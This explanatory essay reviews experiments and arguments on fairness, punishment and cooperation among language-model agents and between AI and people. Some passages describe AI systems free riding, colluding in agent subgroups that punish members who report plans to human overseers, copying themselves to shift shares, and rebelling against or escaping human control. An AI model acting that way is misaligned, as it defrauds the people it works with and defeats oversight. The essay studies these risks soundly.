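The agents in these experiments could not choose whether their group allowed punishment. In an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, people could choose each round between a group that allowed punishments and rewards and one that allowed neither. Many avoided the group with punishments and rewards at first, but about 93% had joined it by the final rounds.

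*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted this experiment for language models. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens that it could contribute. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally within the agent's chosen group. In the sanctioning group, agents could spend up to 20 further tokens on one another. Each token spent either gave another agent one token or took away three. An agent earned 52 tokens per round if everybody contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed.

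| Model | Average contribution | Joined the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Average earnings | Lost to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 | 10.6 |
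| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 43.7 | 1.9 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 43.5 | 2.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 | 3.4 |

The last column follows from the others. Contributions alone would give each agent 40 tokens plus 0.6 for every token contributed. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, so any shortfall below that amount must come from punishment.

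People in the original experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished 1.66 times for every reward. Llama contributed about as much but hardly punished, and every other model also rewarded more often than it punished. Models can therefore reach high contributions without relying on the kind of punishment that people used.

Punishment did little to help the models' earnings. GPT-4o earned the most of any model, even though three others contributed more, because it spent almost nothing on punishment. GPT-4o-mini's agents contributed almost 15 tokens each but finished only 1.4 tokens better off than if nobody had contributed. With high reasoning effort, o3-mini earned less than it would have in a group of complete free riders, though that result, like o1-preview's, comes from a single run.

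These comparisons can't show what would have happened without sanctions, because every agent could choose to join the sanctioning group in every round. Joining did not guarantee cooperation, since o3-mini at medium effort always joined but contributed little more than half its tokens.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues emphasise most that the five reasoning models at the bottom of the table all contributed less than the conventional ones. One of them, o1-mini, contributed 5 tokens or fewer 69% of the time. In its written explanations, it reasoned that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff in a group without sanctions. This is correct under the rules of the game, but the prompt had not given the agents that goal.

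### Selection over generations

A model's first attempt at a game may be a poor guide to how a population of agents would behave after its operators repeatedly replace the least successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes simulated this process with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. In each generation, 12 agents running on the same model each wrote a strategy and then played 12 rounds of a donor game. One agent in each pair could give up some of its resources, and the other received twice that amount. No agent met the same partner twice, but donors could see how much the recipient had recently given, and to whom.

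The richer half survived to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the game started again. After ten generations, Claude's populations had become more cooperative on average, Gemini's had improved little, and GPT-4o's had become less generous.

Even Claude's agents learned to cooperate in only three of the five runs. Average donations in the first generation were at least 50% in those three runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Small differences at the start may therefore determine whether a population learns to cooperate, but five runs are too few to locate a threshold.

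Vallinder and Hughes then let donors spend resources to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's resources. This option appeared to increase Claude's average resources somewhat, sharply reduced Gemini's and made little difference to GPT-4o's. Gemini's agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o's in 1.65% and Claude's in 0.06%.

Claude's figure is so low that punishment itself can hardly explain the improvement. With six pairs per round, 12 rounds twice per generation, ten generations and five runs, there were 7,200 encounters. At 0.06%, Claude's agents would have punished about four times in total. The threat of punishment may have been enough, as Gächter suggested for people, since the agents' prompt included a warning that others might punish them. But without punishment, Claude's results varied greatly from run to run, so the improvement could be partly luck.

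Claude's agents could also deal with free riders by giving them less, which used fewer of their own resources than punishing them. One tenth-generation strategy donated 62% at first, then based its donations mostly on what the recipient had last given, with a separate formula that gave less to anyone who had given under 24%. When Vallinder and Hughes let donors see only the recipient's last donation, and not how the recipient's earlier partners had behaved, cooperation among Claude's agents increased less. The agents apparently made some use of information about whom the recipient had helped or refused.

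The selection procedure also favours second-order free riders, because only the richer half of the agents survives.

### Memorised experiments and fragile prompts

A model that refuses a low offer in the ultimatum game may dislike unfairness, or it may be repeating what people did in experiments described in its training data. Both would produce the same refusals in the standard game, so to tell them apart researchers need a version in which a model that dislikes unfairness would not give the familiar answer.

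Bin Tareaf paid responders 40 points out of 100 whenever they refused an offer. The offers were fixed and ranged from 10 to 50 points, so a player maximizing its points should refuse anything below 40 and accept anything above it. Only one of the 12 models did this, a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1.

Qwen3-32B accepted offers of 33 and 37, although refusing would have paid 40. It refused offers of 30, close to the point where people are usually said to start refusing in the ordinary game. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, including offers of 10. Qwen1.5 and Gemma-2 refused nearly every offer in the ordinary game, even though the offers went up to an equal split. Their refusal rates alone might be mistaken for a strong sense of fairness.

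Small changes in presentation can affect cooperation as much as the payoffs do. When Bin Tareaf reversed only the order in which the prompt listed the two actions in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fell by 58 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and 40 for Llama-3.1. Asking Qwen3-8B to think step by step reduced its cooperation by 99 points.

These are extreme cases. Only the repeated games had enough runs for significance tests. In those games, changing only how the information was presented had a statistically significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the content, such as by telling agents that they were selfish, had a significant effect in 56 of 111. An agent can reasonably respond to new instructions, but if its cooperation depends on which action is listed first, it does not have a stable preference for cooperating.

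Memorised experiments can also affect how agents treat the end of a game. Bin Tareaf changed the Prisoner's Dilemma so that cooperating always paid more. Qwen3-32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds, as players often do in the ordinary game. Teo found a different failure in Qwen 2.5. The largest version sensibly contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but it kept contributing in a round labelled as the last in the prompt. Teo concludes that the model recognises the type of game without working out what to do in each round.

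Another problem is that identical agents can seem to coordinate when they are only responding alike to the same prompt. Bin Tareaf found this in a game about agreeing on a name. When all the agents saw the same ten names in the same order, groups running on six of the models seemed to agree at once, without negotiating. When each agent received its own shuffled list, most groups still reached agreement but took longer. In a public goods game, copies of one model may likewise all contribute the same amount, which can look like a norm that the group maintains. Testing a mixed group, or adding one deliberate free rider, would show whether cooperation lasts when an agent behaves differently.

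Some results are less fragile. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested one cooperative model and one that tended to defect. Both largely kept their behaviour when the researchers changed the game's parameters and rewrote its instructions as a story. Still, a finding about one model under one prompt is weak evidence about language models in general.

### Which models researchers have tested

Most of the models in these experiments are small or out of date, and none were among the leading models of late 2026. The largest models that Teo and Bin Tareaf tested each have 32 billion parameters, and Bin Tareaf says that the benchmark results do not establish how frontier models behave. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues finished their simulations in March 2025. The newest model that Liu and colleagues used dates from May 2025, and the three that Vallinder and Hughes used date from 2024. *Social Catalysts,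 Not Moral Agents* (2026) uses the somewhat newer GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the payoffs in its public goods game include no fines.

More capable models could use their greater skill at working out consequences either to deter free riders or to free ride themselves. In Teo's experiment, only the largest model clearly directed more punishment at low contributors. Teo also cites a benchmark by Affonso, covering 25 models and 38 games, in which capable models defected in the last round of a game with a known end, which Teo's smaller models did not do.

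Existing results show no consistent trend between model size and contributions without punishment. Among Bin Tareaf's Qwen3 models, final contributions without punishment fell from 100% of the endowment in the two smallest to 50% and then to zero in the largest. In the older Qwen2.5 family, they rose from 48% to 79% between the 7-billion and 14-billion versions. Anyone planning to rely on punishment between agents would have to test the specific model they intended to use, and then test any replacement.

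### Training models to be fair

Designers can try to override the preferences a model picks up from its training text, most simply by explaining in the prompt that a situation has a moral side. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested this in repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game. Models often still failed to act morally, especially when doing so would have lowered their own payoffs.

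Fine-tuning changes the model itself through additional training. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, fine-tuned a model on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with rewards that represented moral principles. Some rewards depended on the action and others on its consequences. In their version of the game, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets nothing.

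In the approach based on consequences, for example, an agent's reward could equal the two players' combined points. Cooperating raises that total from 4 to 6 if the partner cooperates, and from 2 to 4 if the partner defects. An agent trained on this reward would therefore have a reason to cooperate in every round, even with a partner that always defected. A rule against defecting on someone who has just cooperated would avoid this weakness, because the agent could still defect against a defector.

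Tennant and colleagues also used moral rewards to make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and found that some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that these games were so similar to the training game that success in them does not prove the model had learned a general principle. The objection is serious because models can respond strongly to familiar features of a game.

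*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes another method. The researchers wrote down a utility function, calculated the best choices under it and fine-tuned GPT-4o to imitate them. They did this for two functions, one describing a purely selfish player and the other describing *homo moralis*, who also considers what would happen if everyone made the same choice.

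In a simplified version of this second function, an agent in the four-player public goods game gives weight *κ* to what it would earn if everybody acted as it does, and weight 1 − *κ* to what it will actually earn. Contributing everything lowers its actual earnings by 12 tokens, but if everyone did the same, each would earn 32 instead of 20. The agent therefore contributes if *κ* is above one half, whatever the others do. One selfish player could make Fehr and Schmidt's fair-minded players stop contributing, but this agent would continue, so a selfish player could exploit it indefinitely.

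The same method could teach inequality aversion, since Fehr and Schmidt's formula is also a utility function, and a computer can calculate which choices maximize it. Altruistic punishment would need different training games, because the Prisoner's Dilemma lets a player retaliate by defecting but has no stage in which an observer gives up some of its own payoff to punish a player for defecting against someone else.

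An engineer who trained a model on such a game would need to check what it had learned. The engineer could test it in games where players have unequal endowments, so that a low contribution does not always mean free riding, and in games where punishing costs so much that it does more harm than good. A model that had learned only to punish whoever gave least would fail both tests, even if it behaved perfectly in the standard game.

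## Whether the mechanism would make powerful AI cooperate with people

In the experiments and simulations so far, the players mostly had similar power. A fine hurt whoever received it, and nobody could seize the common project by force. An AI system much more powerful than people might be unharmed by fines or able to seize the project. Nobody has tested fairness and altruistic punishment in such a system, so the case for and against them rests on arguments, formulas and a few small simulations.

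### The case for moral emotions

Mark Waser of the Digital Wisdom Institute has argued for years that machines need something like a conscience. *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* (Waser, 2014) uses the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt's definition of morality as whatever regulates selfishness and makes cooperative social life possible. Waser thinks emotions are mostly what regulates selfishness in people. A clever person can find an excuse for cheating, but guilt and shame are harder to argue away, and nobody can switch them off at will. He therefore wants machines to have emotions that they cannot modify and that overrule their calculations.

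His example of what can go wrong is Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that could rewrite its own rules. One rule earned a nearly perfect score by listing itself as a discoverer of every promising idea. The programmers eventually had to prevent the program from changing a small part of its code. An agent that could edit its own guilt might find a similar shortcut. Waser (2010), in *Designing a Safe Motivational System for Intelligent Machines*, had already proposed low-level emotions as a safeguard against error, malfunction and sabotage.

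Waser would judge whether an act is moral by scoring its effect on others' ability to pursue goals almost everyone shares, such as survival, self-improvement and community. This score covers more than inequality, because an act can harm everyone equally.

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, make a more modest proposal. They expect a safe AI system to learn human values by observing people, and they want to give it a good first guess at those values. They base the guess on seven emotional systems that neuroscience has identified across mammals, including rage, fear, care and play. The AI might then need fewer examples and make fewer harmful mistakes while it learns.

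Their list includes neither fairness nor punishment on behalf of others. They describe rage as driving an animal against a specific threat, and care as tenderness towards loved ones, especially offspring. The animal experiments found little evidence of inequity aversion and no clear case of altruistic punishment, so an AI that started from mammalian emotions would probably have to learn both traits from people. If this inference is right, Sarma and Hay's proposal supports humanlike emotions in general but gives little support to this particular mechanism.

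*Engineering Pro-Sociality with Autonomous Agents* (Paiva, Santos and Santos, 2018) suggests that a carefully designed minority of agents could get people in a large group to cooperate, for instance by publicising reputations or enforcing norms. The paper sets out a research agenda, not results, but the model by Boyd and colleagues suggests how this might work. In their invented group of 100, free riding becomes unprofitable once five members punish it, but the first punishers lose heavily. Five machines could take on that loss. If the other 95 members began as free riders, each machine would spend 95 tokens in the first round. Its owner could budget for that, but few people would pay it themselves.

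Paiva and colleagues also expect other designers to build agents that serve narrow interests, so the helpful agents would have to keep adapting to them. This is still the most practical version of the proposal because it needs only a few agents, and they can be weak.

### When people cannot punish the stronger side

Waser argued in 2008 that any intelligence with enough foresight would cooperate out of prudence, since ignoring other people's interests works only until "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". According to Waser, Fox and Shulman (2010) object in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* that an AI might be too powerful for people to threaten. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, summarises a talk in which Fox similarly argued that such prudent benevolence depends on others being able to monitor, punish and reward, and that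 people may be unable to do any of these to a superintelligence.

The four-player public goods game gives a rough idea of how quickly deterrence fails as a free rider becomes harder to punish. A free rider gains 12 tokens, and the other three players can cancel that gain by spending 4 tokens between them, because each token spent removes three. If the free rider is better protected and each token removes only half a token, they must spend 24. If each token removes a sixth of a token, they must spend 72, which is everything the three of them earned in that round. If punishment is any weaker, they cannot make free riding unprofitable, however willing they are to punish.

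Waser replies that several diverse minds do better than a single enormous one, so sociability will eventually prevail even if nobody can threaten the AI. But a powerful AI might get the benefits of diversity by running several different programs of its own, without keeping people as partners. Waser also concedes that a badly designed machine could behave like a sociopath long enough to be a problem.

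A stronger reply is that guilt does not depend on fear. An AI that dislikes being ahead has a reason to share even if nobody can hurt it. But Fehr and Schmidt's formula implies that the guilt would have to be very strong in a large group. Suppose that an AI is far ahead of everyone in a group of *n* and gives one token to one person. Its lead over that person falls by two tokens and its lead over each of the other *n* − 2 people falls by one, so its total lead falls by *n*. The gift increases the AI's utility only if

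*β* · *n* / (*n* − 1) > 1, or *β* > (*n* − 1) / *n*.

| Size of group, including the AI | *β* needed before the AI gives |
|---|---|
| 2 | More than 0.5 |
| 4 | More than 0.75 |
| 100 | More than 0.99 |

Fehr and Schmidt estimated a *β* of 0.6 for the most fair-minded people, which is enough to make them share with one person but not with three. At 0.99, the AI would be almost as willing to destroy its wealth as to give it away, because both reduce its lead over everybody. This calculation applies the formula well outside the experiments behind it, and a different formula could behave better. But it does show that a designer cannot expect a level of guilt that works between two players to restrain an AI that deals with millions.

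Paying AI systems to cooperate may work for longer than punishing them. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends making AI systems risk-averse about resources. Under the type of risk aversion it proposes, extra resources eventually add almost no value for the AI, so it mainly compares its chances of getting a decent amount. Such an AI would cooperate if it saw a 95% chance of being paid for cooperating and a 70% chance of rebelling successfully, even if rebellion would bring far more resources. Forethought acknowledges that this no longer holds for an AI that is nearly certain to win.

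### An agent that resents its own share

People mostly want AI systems to work for them without receiving an equal share of the proceeds. An agent that strongly dislikes having less than others would have reason to object from the start. Like Hughes and colleagues' envious agents, it might attack people's wealth even if they had simply started with more.

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define spite as a basic preference, at least under some conditions, for frustrating what others want. Fehr and Schmidt's *α* term arguably fits this definition whenever the agent is behind, because its utility then rises when a richer player loses something. Suppose an agent with an *α* of 1 is 20 tokens behind one other player, and a fight would make it lose 10 tokens and the other player 25. A selfish agent would avoid the fight, but this agent would accept it, because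 the gap would shrink by 15 tokens and its utility would rise by 5.

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* argues that spite is dangerous because a spiteful agent minds less when a conflict destroys resources on both sides, and finds victory more rewarding since the loser ends up with less. Macé and colleagues suggest reducing spite by not selecting agents for how well they do relative to others in multi-agent tasks, and by filtering out human feedback that favours it. The engineering proposal would deliberately give agents a trait close to spite.

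They consider the objection that a less spiteful AI may be easier to exploit. They doubt this outweighs the benefit, partly because other agents would have to notice that the AI had become less spiteful before they could exploit it. The objection is stronger against the engineering proposal, where agents are supposed to know in advance that free riding will provoke punishment.

People could try to remove the grievance by treating the AI better. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that when an AI has unintended preferences that are easy to satisfy, refusing to satisfy them makes the AI an adversary needlessly. A dislike of having less than others, however, is unlikely to remain easy to satisfy. A fixed payment might satisfy an agent that wants a certain amount, but an agent that compares itself with people will want more each time they become richer.

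Designers could instead leave the agent's own earnings out of the comparison, so that it reacts only to inequality among people. This would also fit the principle, which Sarma and Hay take from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a machine should have no purpose of its own. The agent would not react to earning less than people, but it could still punish them too readily, as the language models did when they punished almost any unequal split between strangers.

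Researchers also disagree about whether machines deserve an equal share. According to Waser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes that human needs should always take priority over those of machines. Waser thinks that this would mark people as selfish and put them in more danger, and he wants a morality that doesn't distinguish between biological and artificial minds. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, say that assigning rights to all intelligent machines is misguided, and would build systems that maximise what humans value.

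Equal treatment has a practical problem that does not arise among people, because programs can copy themselves. If ten people and ten agents divide something equally, the people get half. If each agent then starts nine copies of itself, there are 100 agents and the people's share falls to 9%, though no one has broken the fairness rule. This too is an inference. A designer could avoid the problem by counting owners instead of programs, but then each agent would no longer compare itself with every other.

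### Rival ideas of fairness

Even agents that care about fairness may not agree on what it requires. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study what happens when different organisations train their agents separately and the agents then have to deal with each other. In one of their games, two players each choose B or S in every round. If their choices differ, both get nothing. They could coordinate in three sensible ways:

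| | Both play B | Both play S | A coin toss decides between B and S |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player, on average | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Second player, on average | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Poorer player's earnings | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| The two players' earnings multiplied | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |

An agent that wants the highest total will choose B, and one that wants to help the poorer player will choose S. An agent that maximises the product of the two players' earnings, a standard compromise in bargaining theory, will prefer the coin toss. These principles are all impartial, because none depends on which player is labelled first. But if one agent insists on B and the other on S, both earn nothing in every round.

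Punishment can prolong conflict between agents. Stastny and colleagues define a norm as a set of acceptable policies, a test for detecting violations and a policy for punishing them. One of the algorithms they use follows a chosen principle of fairness until the other player departs from it, then switches to punishment. When two such agents follow different principles, each can mistake the other's attempt to cooperate for a violation and punish it.

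A dislike of inequality does not settle this game either. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, if both play B, the first player's utility is 4 − 3*β*, so that player prefers S only if *β* is above two-thirds, which is higher than Fehr and Schmidt estimated for anyone. The second player's utility is 1 − 3*α*, so that player would rather both earned nothing than accept B if *α* is above one-third. The first player can therefore insist on B while the second refuses it.

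Sarma and Hay are more hopeful about such conflicts. In their example, two friends are choosing a restaurant, and one wants Indian food while the other wants Italian. If the first really wants spices and the second noodles, Thai food satisfies both. A more intelligent AI might see many more solutions like this. But some disputes are about who gets more, and in the game above, any alternative that is better for one player than the coin toss is worse for the other.

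Stastny and colleagues propose building agents that can follow more than one norm. An agent that accepts either B or S can cooperate with a partner that accepts only one of them, and this flexibility significantly increased cooperation in their experiments. But a partner can exploit a flexible agent by accepting only the norm that benefits the partner most, so there is still what the researchers call a fundamental tradeoff between being easy to cooperate with and being hard to exploit.

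### Refusing some unfair offers

Yudkowsky (2013) proposed a way to limit that exploitation without refusing every bargain that seems unfair. His example in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* is four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma between agents that can read each other's code. Each gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. Suppose the other agent offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, provided you cooperate in all four. You would get 9 and it would get 14. Although 9 is better than 8, Yudkowsky thinks you should refuse, because otherwise every agent that reads your code will make you the same offer.

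But the other agent may honestly believe that the fair result is 11 for you and 13 for it. Accepting that would reward agents for adopting self-serving ideas of fairness. Yudkowsky would accept a bargain that gives you 10 and the other agent 11. The other agent then gets less than the 12 it would have had under your idea of fairness, so it gains nothing by having a different view, and both of you still do better than the 8 you would get from a complete breakdown. His rule is to accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than they would under a fair one.

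Comments on the post discuss a more generous version in which each agent gets what the other considers its fair share, here 11 for you and 12 for the other agent instead of 10 and 11. But the other agent now gets 12 however much it claims for itself, so without Yudkowsky's small penalty it has no reason to moderate its claims. *Cooperative Oracles* later formalized the idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited.

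A later version of the rule uses chance, which makes it suitable for the ultimatum game. Suppose that two players are dividing 10, the responder considers 5 each to be fair, and the proposer wants to keep 6. The responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then averages just under 6 × 5/6 = 5, so it would have done slightly better by proposing an equal split. In general, if the proposer tries to keep *k*, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/*k*:

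| Proposer tries to keep | Responder accepts just under | Responder's average | Average lost to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Always accepts | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 83% | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 71% | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 63% | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 56% | 0.6 | 4.4 |

If the responder also widens the safety margin a little for more unequal offers, a greedier proposer always does worse. The responder still accepts even the most unequal offers in the table more than half the time, so relatively little is lost to honest disagreement. A responder with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences and an *α* of 1 does worse on both counts. It accepts any offer of at least a third, so a proposer can keep almost 6.7 without risk, and it refuses anything lower.

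The chance rule has its own weaknesses. If the proposer can try again after a refusal, it can ask for 9 first and offer an equal split only if that fails, which would earn it about 7.2 on average. The responder could refuse all second offers, but it would then also lose deals that the proposer had honestly improved. The rule also works only if the proposer knows it beforehand and believes that the responder will follow it. The proposer may try to commit first by announcing that it will demand 6 whatever the responder does, and both sides have the same incentive to commit first.

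Yudkowsky adds that the responder must take the other side's alternatives into account, which is where unequal power matters again. Suppose that the proposer still gets *o* after a refusal. To make a demand for 6 unprofitable, the responder has to accept with a probability below (5 − *o*)/(6 − *o*):

| What the proposer gets after a refusal | Highest safe chance of acceptance |
|---|---|
| 0 | Just under 83% |
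| 2 | Just under 75% |
| 4 | Just under 50% |
| 5 or more | No probability works |

Limited retaliation is a good rule for agents that need each other, but it does not make an AI need people. As an AI becomes better able to manage without people, people have to refuse a larger share of its unfair offers to give it a reason to make fair ones, until refusing no longer has any effect.

### Norms that serve only the agents

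The essay *Morality as Cooperation Part II* argues that agents with almost any goal have reason to cooperate, because cooperation brings money, computing power and other things that help with most goals. But its sequel, *Morality as Cooperation Part III*, notes that agents that deal mainly with one another may form a subgroup with its own moral code. An AI that trades mostly with other AIs may therefore lose little by treating people badly.

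Adding punishment to such a group would not necessarily make it treat outsiders better, because punishment can stabilise almost any norm. Punishment could also make the group harder to correct. If a member reported a plan to the humans in charge or refused to take part, it would be breaking the group's norm, and the others might punish it as they would a free rider.

A natural remedy is to let people join in enforcement, like the honking drivers in Vinitsky and colleagues' example. But if AI agents act much faster than people and issue 95 of every 100 punishments, an agent that learns norms from those punishments will mostly learn what other agents disapprove of. A designer could give human disapproval more weight, but this would abandon the idea of enforcement without a central authority.

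Cooperation among AI systems can also protect people. Macé and colleagues hope that AI systems with good aims will form alliances to deter dangerous ones, and they worry that spite would make such alliances less likely. Waser wants every machine to have an unbreakable aversion to having no equal, because he thinks a single unrivalled power does a community more harm than good. If several AI systems remained about equally strong, they could still punish one another after people had lost the ability to punish them. They would do this on people's behalf only if their norms protected people.

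### Punishment by an institution

A designer could have an institution punish offences with graduated sanctions, which start small and increase if the offender persists, instead of letting every agent punish as it sees fit. Nobody has compared the two systems among powerful AI agents, so the advantages and drawbacks below are inferences from earlier results and simple arithmetic.

An institution can make fewer mistakes than agents who punish alone. Suppose that each of three agents misjudges an honest contributor 5% of the time, and that their errors are independent. If each agent can fine the contributor alone, the chance of at least one wrongful fine is about 14%. If an institution requires two of the three to agree, the chance falls to about 0.7%. But copies of the same model would probably make the same mistakes, so a vote among them would add almost no protection.

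Graduated sanctions also make the remaining mistakes less harmful. In the four-player game, where free riding gains 12 tokens, an institution might take 3 tokens for a first offence, 9 for a second and 15 for a third. An honest player wrongly accused once would lose only 3 tokens, but a deliberate offender would gain 9 on the first offence and 3 on the second before losing 3 on the third. An AI agent might also escape its record by returning under another name or sending a fresh copy, so the institution would have to track both the agents and whoever runs them.

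Fining the owner would also help in cases where nobody is morally responsible for the harm an agent causes. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses the objection that when a sophisticated military robot causes harm, neither the programmers nor the commanders nor the machine may be morally responsible, which leaves nobody to punish. Deterrence only requires someone who will respond to the penalty. A company that loses money whenever its agents cheat has a reason to retrain them, even if fines have no direct effect on the agents.

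Central enforcement also avoids the second-order problem, because every member can pay for it through a fee and none can save money by leaving punishment to the others. The food-sharing simulation is further evidence for central enforcement, since outside enforcers did better in it than unrestricted punishers.

An institution can also serve the wrong people. Waser's examples of dangerous power are governments that wealthy groups have captured and corporations that the law requires to behave like sociopaths. An institution that relied on AI systems to investigate and judge would be vulnerable to the agents it was supposed to control.

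Graduated sanctions are also unsuited to irreversible offences, because they depend on the offender returning for another round and on everyone surviving the first offence. People could use them for small, frequent breaches, such as an agent taking more than its share of computing time, but would have to prevent the most dangerous acts by limiting what an agent can reach. Both methods work only while people can still cut off an AI's access and computing power, so an institution would have to establish that control before the AI was strong enough to resist it.
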